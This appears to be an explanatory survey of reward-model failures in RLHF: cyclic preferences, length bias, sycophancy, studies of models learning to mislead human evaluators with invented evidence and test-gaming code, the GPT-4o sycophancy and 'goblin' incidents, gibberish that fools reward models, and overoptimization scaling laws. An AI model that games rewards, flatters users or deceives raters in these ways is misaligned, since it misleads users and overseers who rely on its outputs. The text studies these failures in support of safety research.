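Researchers still dispute the statistics. In *Violations of transitive preference*, Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024) report that more accurate methods find significant cycles in the majority choices of three of Tversky's eight students. Tversky had found them in five, and a 1985 reanalysis found them in one. Across four replications, they find strong evidence against consistent majority choices for just over 20% of participants, although at least one of those studies selected its participants as Tversky did. It is fairly safe to conclude that some people, but not most, have reliable cycles when an experimenter designs the options to produce them.

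Much of this dispute doesn't matter for a reward model, because its scores have to match how often one answer beats another, whatever causes those rates. The professor is consistent every day, but no single score for each of the three meeting places matches her choices over the term, unless the score also takes the day into account. Tversky's majority criterion is the right test of whether one score can agree with the majorities, even if it may be a poor test of whether a person is irrational. Developers also fit that score to the choices of many people together. When Birnbaum and Gutierrez pooled their students' choices, the majority preferred the gamble with the better odds in all ten pairs, in both versions of the experiment. The majority ranking was therefore consistent, even though Tversky had designed the gambles to produce cycles.

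### When consistent people form a cyclic majority

Swamy and colleagues cite May (1954), *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, on group preferences, but the paper is mainly about individuals. May argued that utility theory cannot describe people's preferences even approximately in many economic situations, because people who judge by several criteria will have circular preferences. Tversky listed the paper among earlier experiments that had found no significant violation of transitivity.

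Regenwetter and colleagues included May's data in a reanalysis of 107 sets of choices pooled across people. Twelve sets fell outside the range that individuals with consistent preferences could produce. Four of them did so significantly, which is about as many as chance would give at the 5% level. The data could still contain majority cycles, because individuals with consistent preferences can produce such cycles as a group (the Condorcet paradox).

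Munos and colleagues give a version of the paradox in which three people each score three answers:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Person 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |

Persons 1 and 3 prefer y₁ to y₂, persons 2 and 3 prefer y₂ to y₃, and persons 1 and 2 prefer y₃ to y₁. All three answers have an average score of 5. If the scores measured the same thing for everyone, the answers would be tied, but comparisons record only each person's ranking.

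Changing one person's preference can break the cycle. If person 1 preferred y₁ to y₃, then y₁ would beat both other answers. Three people can rank three answers in 216 combinations, and only 12 of these, or 5.6%, produce a cycle. When Liu and colleagues divided large populations at random among the six possible rankings, about 6% of the divisions produced a cyclic majority.

### Do more answers make a cycle certain?

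Six percent may seem small, but a language model can give far more than three answers to a prompt. Liu and colleagues proved that under a standard model of random rankings, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as answers are added. In this model every answer has a positive weight λ. Each labeler independently builds a ranking from the top down, picking the next answer with a probability proportional to its weight among those that remain. If there are at least three labelers and n answers, and all the weights lie between two fixed positive limits, then

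P(at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁ · e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that may depend on the limits and the number of labelers.

The probability rises so fast because more answers make more groups of three, any of which can contain a cycle. If all weights are equal and there are three labelers, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of a cycle, the 5.6% found above. Groups that share no answers are independent. Thirty answers make ten such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)¹⁰, or about 44%. With 300 answers it is more than 99%.

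This result is weaker evidence against reward models than it appears. A hundred answers contain 161,700 sets of three, and a cycle in one of them is enough to satisfy the theorem, even if almost all the others are consistent.

A more serious limitation is that the theorem describes panels of a fixed size. In the same model, a randomly chosen labeler ranks answer i above answer j with probability λᵢ/(λᵢ + λⱼ), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithm of λ as the score. One score per answer therefore represents the whole population's preferences exactly, and the cycles come from asking only a few of its members. For three answers with weights 4, 2 and 1, three random labelers produce a cycle about 2.5% of the time, while 101 labelers do so less than 0.1% of the time. With enough comparisons, a reward model would learn the correct scores.

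Cycles last longest among answers of nearly equal weight, because it takes many labelers to settle a close comparison. Adding answers within the same range of weights makes more of them nearly equal. But a cycle made of close comparisons does little harm. In one example from Liu and colleagues, three answers form a cycle with majorities of 51%, 51% and 54%. A policy that always gave the second answer would lose to the first only 51% of the time and would beat the third. A fourth answer in the example beats all three, so the cycle doesn't affect which answer is best.

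They also proved that in their model such an unbeaten answer becomes rare as n grows. With three labelers, the chance that one exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This result also concerns a fixed panel. In the population, the answer with the largest weight beats every other, unless another has the same weight.

Real prompts differ from the model in ways that can make cycles rarer or more persistent. When someone asks for the capital of France, nearly everyone rejects a wrong answer, so its weight is close to zero and any cycle is likely to involve only correct answers. Shared standards can also rule out cycles. Suppose that answers differ only in length and each labeler prefers whichever answer is closer to their own ideal length. With an odd number of labelers and no ties, the favorite answer of the labeler with the median ideal length beats all the others, and the majority ranking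 contains no cycle.

But people could also fall into three groups of similar size, each sharing the ranking of one person in the table. One group might care most about brevity, another about detail and the third about tone. Larger samples would then confirm the cycle instead of removing it. We can't use the theorem to estimate how often real groups are divided this way, because it assumes that everyone's ranking comes from the same distribution.

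### What comparisons of language model answers show

Swamy and colleagues argue that no single option is likely to suit everyone, citing high rates of disagreement among people who label language model data. But disagreement alone does not rule out a score, as the earlier split between 75 and 25 labelers showed.

In the InstructGPT data that Ouyang and colleagues collected, two labelers agreed about 73% of the time. If all comparisons were equally difficult, this rate would fit fixed preferences, with 84% of labelers preferring one answer and 16% the other. It would fit equally well if all labelers preferred the same answer but each chose the wrong one 16% of the time. In both cases, two labelers would disagree with probability 2 × 0.16 × 0.84 ≈ 0.27. Asking the same labelers the same questions again, as Birnbaum did with his participants, could distinguish these explanations. Neither explanation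 requires cyclic preferences.

Disagreement among people with consistent preferences can create a cycle only where opinion is fairly evenly divided. The majorities in a three-way cycle add up to at most 200%, so at least one of them is no larger than 67%. On a comparison that close, two random labelers agree at most 56% of the time. Average agreement of 73% is compatible with many such comparisons, but it doesn't show whether they form cycles.

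The usual ways of collecting data would also hide many cycles. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank up to nine answers at once, and a ranking cannot contain a cycle, even if the same person's choices would have formed one in separate comparisons. A cycle needs at least three answers, so datasets with only one preferred and one rejected answer per prompt cannot show one.

Even where a dataset contains all three comparisons, errors alone will produce apparent cycles. If the true preference is a consistent ranking, and one labeler judges the three pairs separately and errs independently on each with probability e, the answers form a cycle with probability e(1 − e). This would be about 13% of cases at the 16% error rate above, and 25% if the labeler guesses every time. A count of cycles is therefore weak evidence of cyclic preferences without an estimate of the error rate.

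These data show that labelers often choose differently, but not how much of this is error and how much is lasting disagreement. They also do not establish that preferences are cyclic. To measure cycles, a developer would have to show many labelers all three pairs from the same three answers, separately and more than once. Swamy and colleagues tested how well an algorithm handles cycles they had built by combining artificial subgroups, so their experiments do not measure how often human preferences are cyclic.

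There is more direct evidence of cycles in AI judges, which are language models that compare answers in place of people. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that their preferences were nontransitive on the AlpacaEval benchmark, and that the ranking of the tested models depended on which baseline model they were compared with. Because the policy learns from the judge's verdicts, a cycle in the judge's preferences can affect the policy even if the people the judge is meant to imitate have no cycles. A training method that handles cycles correctly would then reproduce the judge's mistake.

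## How do language models exploit a learned reward model?

A reward model gives higher scores to responses with features that correlated with approval in its training comparisons. Training the policy on those scores then makes the features more common, whether or not they are what people wanted.

### From a slight preference to a habit

Suppose labelers see pairs of equally good answers, one with a bulleted list and one without, and choose the list 55% of the time. A Bradley-Terry reward model fitted to these choices scores the answer with the list higher by log(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20. If 20% of the reference policy's answers contain a list, the exact solution of the training objective raises that share to 65% with β = 0.1 and to 93% with β = 0.05. The reward model captures the labelers' slight preference accurately, but with the smaller β, nearly every answer contains a list.

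Real preference data often contains what researchers call spurious features, which people don't value in themselves but which accompany something they do value. Careful answers tend to be longer than careless ones, so a reward model can predict many choices from length without detecting care. But a policy can learn to add length without adding care, which is usually easier than learning to write carefully. Length then stops being a sign of quality, but the reward model still scores longer answers higher.

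In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write that policies exploit patterns such as length, Markdown formatting, certain word sequences and emojis. They explain that the problem grows during training because the reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes. The reward model therefore scores text that looks less and less like the answers it learned from, and its errors increase.

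Training selects for answers that the reward model overrates, so these errors do not average out. If 100 equally good answers receive scores containing random errors with a standard deviation of one point, the top score will be about 2.5 points too high. A policy under training samples far more than 100 answers, and it can learn what the overrated ones have in common.

### Reward model errors and rater errors

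In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three measures of an answer. The first is its true quality, such as whether it is correct, which experts with unlimited time might establish. The second is the approval of ordinary human raters, who are often in a hurry. The third is the reward used in training, which is usually a model's prediction of that approval.

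A gap between the second and third measures is an error in the reward model. The model may have been trained on too few comparisons, lacked information that the raters had, or learned a spurious feature. More data or a better model can reduce this kind of error.

When raters' judgments of an answer differ from its actual quality, the raters have made an error. If they approve of a confident answer with an invented statistic, a reward model that predicts their judgments perfectly will also score that answer highly. More comparisons from the same raters will only make a reward model match their judgments more closely, including the mistaken ones. Reducing this error takes raters with more time, better tools or more expertise.

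To tell whether a language model is exploiting the reward model's errors or the raters' own, developers can show the raters its high-scoring answers. If the raters dislike them, the error is in the reward model. If the raters like them but a careful expert finds them wrong, the error is the raters'. Wen and colleagues consider the second case more harmful, because raters who don't recognize an answer as bad won't reject it.

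### Longer answers

Models tend to write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement in reward came from length alone. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to general questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD consists of conversations with automatically generated preferences.

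They sorted the answers from before and after training into groups of similar length, each spanning 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), and compared the rewards within each group. Any gain that remained could not come from length. In a second experiment they replaced the learned reward with a simple formula,

reward = 1 − |length / target length − 1|,

which is highest when an answer has exactly the target length and ignores its content. The targets were longer than the original model's typical answers. A panel of language models imitating human raters then compared the results with the original model's answers.

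| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often the data prefer the longer answer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between learned reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after PPO | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate after training on the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate after training on length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

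On WebGPT, almost all of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Training on the length formula worked about as well as training on the learned reward on all three datasets. The simulated raters may favor long answers, but that can't fully explain the result, because taking the longest of eight answers from the original WebGPT model gave longer text than training on the formula did, yet won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked repetitive padding, so the policy had to become more descriptive to reach the target length.

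The raters preferred longer answers only weakly (55.7% of the time in WebGPT), but the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues traced this to how the model learned. Its predictions remained uncertain on most training pairs and became confident on a small set of easy ones, where the longer answer usually won. When its confident predictions were wrong, they nearly always favored the longer answer.

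They then removed pairs until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often. On WebGPT, this cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, so it had learned little besides length. On Stack, accuracy fell from 70% to 62%, but a policy trained on the new scores wrote shorter answers than the original model and beat the standard PPO policy 57% of the time. The reward model was the main problem in that case. On RLCD, balancing the data hardly changed the correlation with length.

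These models were small and are now old, but newer ones have the same bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five high-quality reward models, including the best available, and found problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found biases toward the styles of particular language models and biases related to the order of answers.

### Agreement with the user

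Sycophancy means seeking approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user who is wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in all five assistants they tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. The assistants praised a text more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. They also abandoned correct answers when the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", and Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

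To test whether human preferences encourage this, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from a public Anthropic dataset. They had GPT-4 describe how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. They then used these features to predict which answer the rater chose, and were right 71.3% of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

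Agreement with the user was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer raters preferred. Raters also favored truthful answers, other things being equal. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, close to the slight preference for lists in the earlier example. An effect this small can still change a policy a great deal if training optimizes for it strongly enough.

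Sharma and colleagues also tested the reward model separately from the raters, using prompts in which a user stated one of 266 common misconceptions. Anthropic's reward model for Claude 2 gave a persuasive answer that agreed with the user a higher score than a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. Crowdworkers who could not look anything up also preferred the truthful explanation, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Part of the error came from people, so more comparisons of the same kind would not remove it. The test was deliberately difficult, since each sycophantic answer was the best of 4,096 attempts.

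Some forms of sycophancy, such as repeating a user's mistakes, increased during reinforcement learning against this reward model. But two forms decreased when the researchers sampled up to 32 answers and kept the one the reward model scored highest. The language model was also sycophantic before reinforcement learning began, so earlier stages of training must have contributed.

Later work has weakened the idea that people simply reward flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophantic. They used a language model to grade how much each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In the Anthropic dataset, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap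 was 8.6 points in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset from five countries.

Much of this preference was appropriate. In the Anthropic data, the gap was 14.5 points for valid factual claims but only 3.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal ones. Chatbot Arena voters were a worrying exception, with a gap of 23.4 points on the invalid claims, while Community Alignment raters slightly preferred the less agreeable answers on those claims. How much raters encourage sycophancy thus depends on who they are and what the developer asks them to do.

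Even appropriate preferences can mislead a reward model. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will often approve of responses that agree with them, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that a model may learn to associate agreement with approval in general. It would then reward agreement with users who are wrong, although no rater had done so. Sycophancy can also come from a written rubric. In an experiment, they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the scores of an AI judge, using rubrics that either stressed or played down values likely to make the judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy. Rubrics that stressed these values produced about three percentage points more inappropriate agreement than those that played them down.

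None of these studies shows how much of a finished assistant's sycophancy comes from preference training. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) similarly notes that the many evaluations of sycophancy establish where it occurs but not what causes it.

### Wrong answers that convince people

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF could make wrong answers more convincing to people, even if the developers did not intend it. In the first task, the model answered questions about passages of roughly 5,000 tokens by picking one of two answers and arguing for it. Human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second task, the model wrote programs, which computer science and engineering students had ten minutes to check. The reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests for its problem, because the students tended to check programs with a few simple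 tests.

After training, people approved of the models' answers more often, by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted more of the wrong answers after training. In the reading task, the share they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2% with a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes, and from 41.0% to 65.1% with one built for the task. For programs, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%, even though the students spent slightly longer checking.

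After training, the arguments were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. The programs were harder to read and better at passing simple tests. In one example, the trained model's program passed all the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the benchmark's. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems with the setup in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that it cut the reading passages down to a few hundred tokens during training. They estimated that 86 to 88% of the questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward models saw only the question, the two possible answers and the argument, not the passage. Because the policy could seldom work out the right answer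 and the reward model could not check it, training could improve little except persuasion.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward model. They gave the full passage to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had fallen slightly in the original setup. When they kept Llama 3.1 but again cut the passage short for the policy and hid it from the reward model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell.

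According to the check, Wen and colleagues replied that they had limited the information by design, since judges in earlier research had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other aids, and that Wen and colleagues' paper never mentions the restriction. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the human study or the other two settings, but they found that the code also cut off about a third of the programming problems.

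Even so, people accepted more wrong answers from the trained models. But the reading experiment is poor evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect, because a developer would normally let the reward model see the material needed to judge an answer. The experiment also shows how the two kinds of error can be connected. The reward model lacked the passage, an error that better information can fix. But the arguments that exploited this weakness also worked on people who had the passage but too little time to read it.

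### Two cases in ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28.

The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, which made the answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

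Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the users' reactions than to the testers' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

This looks mainly like rater error. A reward model that perfectly predicted users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would still have favored agreeable answers, and the trial with users could not expose the problem because it measured much the same kind of approval. But OpenAI changed several things at once and described its explanation as an early assessment, so we don't know how much the new reward contributed. OpenAI also suspected that ChatGPT's memory of users made sycophancy worse in some cases. Bhattacharjee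 and colleagues later found that putting a matching user profile before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models, without further training.

The second case was harmless but better documented. After OpenAI released GPT-5.1 in November 2025, mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175%, and they rose further with GPT-5.4. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to an optional "Nerdy" personality, which was meant to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. This personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", almost 80 times as many per answer as the rest of ChatGPT.

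OpenAI compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same training tasks that contained neither word. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the creature answers higher. Creature metaphors had evidently become a sign of playfulness, and the policy learned to produce them. OpenAI does not explain how it built this reward, so the preference may have come from people's judgments or from the scoring system itself.

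The habit also spread beyond the Nerdy personality. The reward applied only to answers given with the Nerdy instructions, but as training made mentions of goblins more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI had also reused some of the model's answers as examples for later training. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

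OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words from its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then and still mentioned goblins too often, so the company added an instruction against mentioning them in its coding tool, Codex. Removing a faulty reward does not undo what a model has already learned from it, or clean the data the model has produced in the meantime.

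### Meaningless text with high scores

Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, found that reward models can give very high scores to meaningless text, which, unlike longer or more flattering answers, does not even resemble what people might want. They used reinforcement learning to find such text, with only the scores to guide the search. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which ranked first on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models.

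GPT-5's answers scored 17.48 on average. The meaningless texts averaged 33.64 with one version of the search and 43.78 with another, and in the second version all 800 outscored the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt. If we read these scores as Bradley-Terry scores, the second version's average lead of 26.3 points means a person would prefer the GPT-5 answer about once in 260 billion comparisons.

The reward model gave random strings of tokens an average score of −3.42, and none beat a GPT-5 answer. Optimization found high-scoring gibberish, but such text is rare enough that random sampling found none. This explains how a reward model can do well on a benchmark of ordinary answers and still fail as a training target.

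This is purely an error of the reward model, since any human reader would reject the text. It is also an extreme case, because the researchers removed the KL penalty and deliberately searched outside natural language, where a normal policy would rarely go. A strong enough penalty would far outweigh the scores of such strings, because the reference policy gives them almost no probability. The result is evidence of how wrong the scores can be, but it doesn't predict what developers' chatbots will write.

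### The proxy compression hypothesis

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, try to explain these failures with a single account, which they call the proxy compression hypothesis. They start from the gap between the true value of an answer, r\*, and the proxy reward, r̃:

Δ(y) = r\*(y) − r̃(y).

Reward hacking happens when training shifts probability toward answers that raise the learned reward r̃ while lowering the true value r\*. The true value depends on many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The evaluator compresses these features into a simpler signal, so it gives the same score to answers that differ in ways people care about. For example, a valid proof and a fabricated one might score equally well.

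Under the hypothesis, three forces work together. Compression creates blind spots, where an answer can get worse without losing reward. Optimization pushes the policy into these blind spots because a high score is easier to reach there. The evaluator and the policy also adapt to each other over repeated rounds of training, which can preserve the blind spots instead of removing them.

Wang and colleagues sort exploits by what the policy takes advantage of. The simplest exploits rely on surface features such as length and agreement, which they call "survivor features" because they survive the compression. Others fabricate reasoning to reach a rewarded answer, or manipulate the judge. The most serious interfere with the tests or tools used for checking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) documents many recent cases of this interference among coding agents.

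Much of this restates Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The hypothesis adds a reason why models exploit easily detected features. Length in WebGPT fits well, since the reward model kept length and lost most other features. Goblins also fit, as an easy way to signal playfulness. The third force covers something that Goodhart's law leaves out when the measure stays fixed. In the goblin case, however, the feedback ran through the model's training examples, and OpenAI does not report that the evaluator adapted.

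A policy can exploit an evaluator that gives the wrong weights to different qualities of an answer. Suppose an answer's true value is twice its accuracy plus its warmth, but the evaluator simply adds the two. An answer with accuracy 5 and warmth 5 then gets the same score as one with accuracy 2 and warmth 8, though their true values are 15 and 12. If warmth is easier to produce, the policy will move toward the worse answer. The word "compression" can suggest that the problem is reducing quality to one number, but the true value r\* in the hypothesis is also one number. An evaluator with the right weights would still output a single number and give many different answers the same score, but only when they were equally good.

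The experiments support this distinction. Balancing the Stack data made the reward model less dependent on length, and giving it the reading passage helped raise accuracy to 72% in the repeat of Wen and colleagues' experiment. In both cases the reward model still produced one score per answer. Wang and colleagues could reply that a missing passage is also compression, since they include limited context among its causes. But if compression covers missing inputs, limited model capacity and crude outputs, developers can learn little from the hypothesis about which of them to fix.

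The gibberish result fits the idea of blind spots less well. The reward model scored meaningless text far above good answers, rather than scoring them the same, and had no relevant data for that kind of text. The hypothesis can attribute this to optimization reaching outputs where the proxy extrapolates poorly, but that explanation already appears in earlier accounts of overoptimization.

As it stands, the hypothesis is more useful for classifying exploits than for predicting them. It offers no way to measure how much an evaluator compresses, so researchers can't use it to determine in advance which feature a policy will exploit or how much harm a given amount of training will do.

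## How does the damage grow with optimization?

Researchers would need an enormous number of human judgments to measure the true quality of answers throughout training and find the point where further training against a reward model starts to make them worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model instead of human judges.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used the 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT as its gold standard. This gold model labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The paper trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. It then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the policy's answers with the gold model. Because the gold model's scores determined every label, the preferences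 contained no cycles, so the measured damage came entirely from errors in the proxies.

### Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues optimized with PPO and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the original policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n sampling depends only on n. Let u be the share of the policy's answers that score lower than a given answer. That answer wins only if the other n − 1 answers all score lower, so selection multiplies its probability by n · u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this factor over the selected answers gives

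KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or less if some answers tie.

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, whose average gold score is set to zero. Gao and colleagues found that these formulas fit the gold score R:

- best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α reflects the early gains, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce them. Both depend on the reward model and the optimization method.

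For best-of-n, the slope α − 2βd reaches zero at d = α/(2β), where the gold score peaks at α²/(4β). All the gains are gone at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, the slope α − β − β log d reaches zero at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the gold score peaks at βd. All the gains are gone at e times that distance, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence.

The table shows a best-of-n curve with α = 1 and β = 0.25, values chosen for illustration.

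| Answers sampled (n) | KL | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

This curve peaks at about 150 answers and would return to zero only at about 24 million. Best-of-n sampling is a fairly gentle form of optimization because KL grows only with the logarithm of n.

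Gao and colleagues found the formulas by trial and error rather than deriving them from theory. But they chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start of optimization, because its slope there is infinite.

Results for individual prompts are much noisier than these averages. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the best of 10 answers by proxy score was "A sponge". The best of 100 was a sentence about tornadoes, with a higher proxy score but a much lower gold score. The best of 30,000 was about potholes, and the gold model scored it slightly above "A sponge". The gold model makes mistakes too, and the experiment does not measure the gap between its scores and what people want.

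The same pattern occurs in practice, though. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* reports that in RLHF runs, the training reward often keeps climbing while other evaluations peak and then decline.

### What moves the peak?

Larger proxy reward models did better. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for every size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew. Even a modest fall in β matters because the peak's position and height depend on an exponential with β in its exponent. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from d = 2.7 to d = 4.5 and raises its height from 1.36 to 1.79.

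More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but making four passes over the same data did not improve it.

Policy size mattered less than Gao and colleagues expected, though they tested only two sizes. The 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

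Gao and colleagues' result on the KL penalty is more troubling for standard RLHF. The penalty made training settle earlier on the same curve of gold score against KL, much as stopping early would have, so it did not improve the gold score at any given KL. They caution that this may depend heavily on the training settings, and they ran their other experiments without a penalty.

KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning used far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Compared at equal proxy scores instead, the two methods had much more similar curves, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

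Gao and colleagues' formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh labels might help. Suppose a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and trains a new reward model on fresh labels before each. If α and β stay the same and the rounds' distances add up to d, the final gold score is βd log k higher than with a single round. Going from one round to two then helps as much as going from two to four. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

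### Why selection favors errors

We can write an answer's proxy score as U = V + X, where V is its true value and X is the reward model's error. Choosing answers with a high U favors both good answers and overrated ones. The distributions of V and X determine how much of a high U comes from each.

Suppose that they are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The covariance of V with U is then just the variance of V. The expected true value at a given score is the score times this covariance divided by the variance of U:

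E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

If quality and error vary equally, on average half of a high score is error. With a standard deviation of one point for each, the best of 100 answers scores about 3.5 on average, of which 1.8 is quality. The best of 60,000 scores about 6.0, of which 3.0 is quality. The score consistently overstates quality, but the answers keep getting better. Gao and colleagues conclude that this kind of error can explain why gold scores rise more slowly than proxy scores, but not why they fall.

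Independent errors can't make the policy worse than it was at the start, whatever their distribution. If two answers are equally likely to receive any given error, the better one is more likely to score high. So any method that favors answers purely by their score, such as best-of-n, selects answers that are on average at least as good as the original policy's.

But the benefit of choosing the highest-scoring answer can disappear if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Suppose an error exceeds x with probability 1/x², for x of at least 1, while true values are still normal with a standard deviation of 1. Among 10,000 answers, the largest error is typically over 100 points, but the best answer is only about 4 points better than average. The answer with the largest error almost always gets the top score,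 and its quality is about average. As more answers are sampled, the quality of the chosen answer rises at first but eventually falls back to average.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that a KL penalty does not always prevent reward hacking. If the reference policy's rewards are heavy-tailed, some policies have an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy. If the true values are light-tailed, these policies are no better than the reference policy in the limit as the KL divergence goes to zero.

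Such a policy gives extremely overrated answers slightly more often and leaves the rest nearly unchanged. With the errors above, one answer in 100 million is overrated by more than 10,000 points. A policy that gives such answers one time in a thousand raises its average reward by about 20 points at a KL divergence of only 0.01. Its other 999 answers in every thousand are as good as before. If the rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.14.

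Kwa and colleagues proved that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and there is no upper limit on how good answers can be, the true value of the optimal policy grows without bound as the developer reduces the penalty.

The first theorem shows only that bad policies with low KL divergence exist. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that other policies can earn high rewards too, and that training may not find the bad ones. They think the danger is greater when developers fix the KL divergence at a target. The policy can then gain more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, which makes its other answers worse.

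They also measured the rewards from two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were close to a normal distribution, which suggests light-tailed errors. Its scores for random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They searched for high-scoring strings but found none worth using. The best one scored about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, but producing it even 1% of the time would add 13 units of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02 points.

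These models were small, and the search was limited. In 2026, Zhang and colleagues found gibberish that scored much higher, which suggests that a stronger search can find worse errors. Under a KL penalty, however, the effect of such text depends on how likely the reference policy is to write it as well as how highly the reward model scores it.

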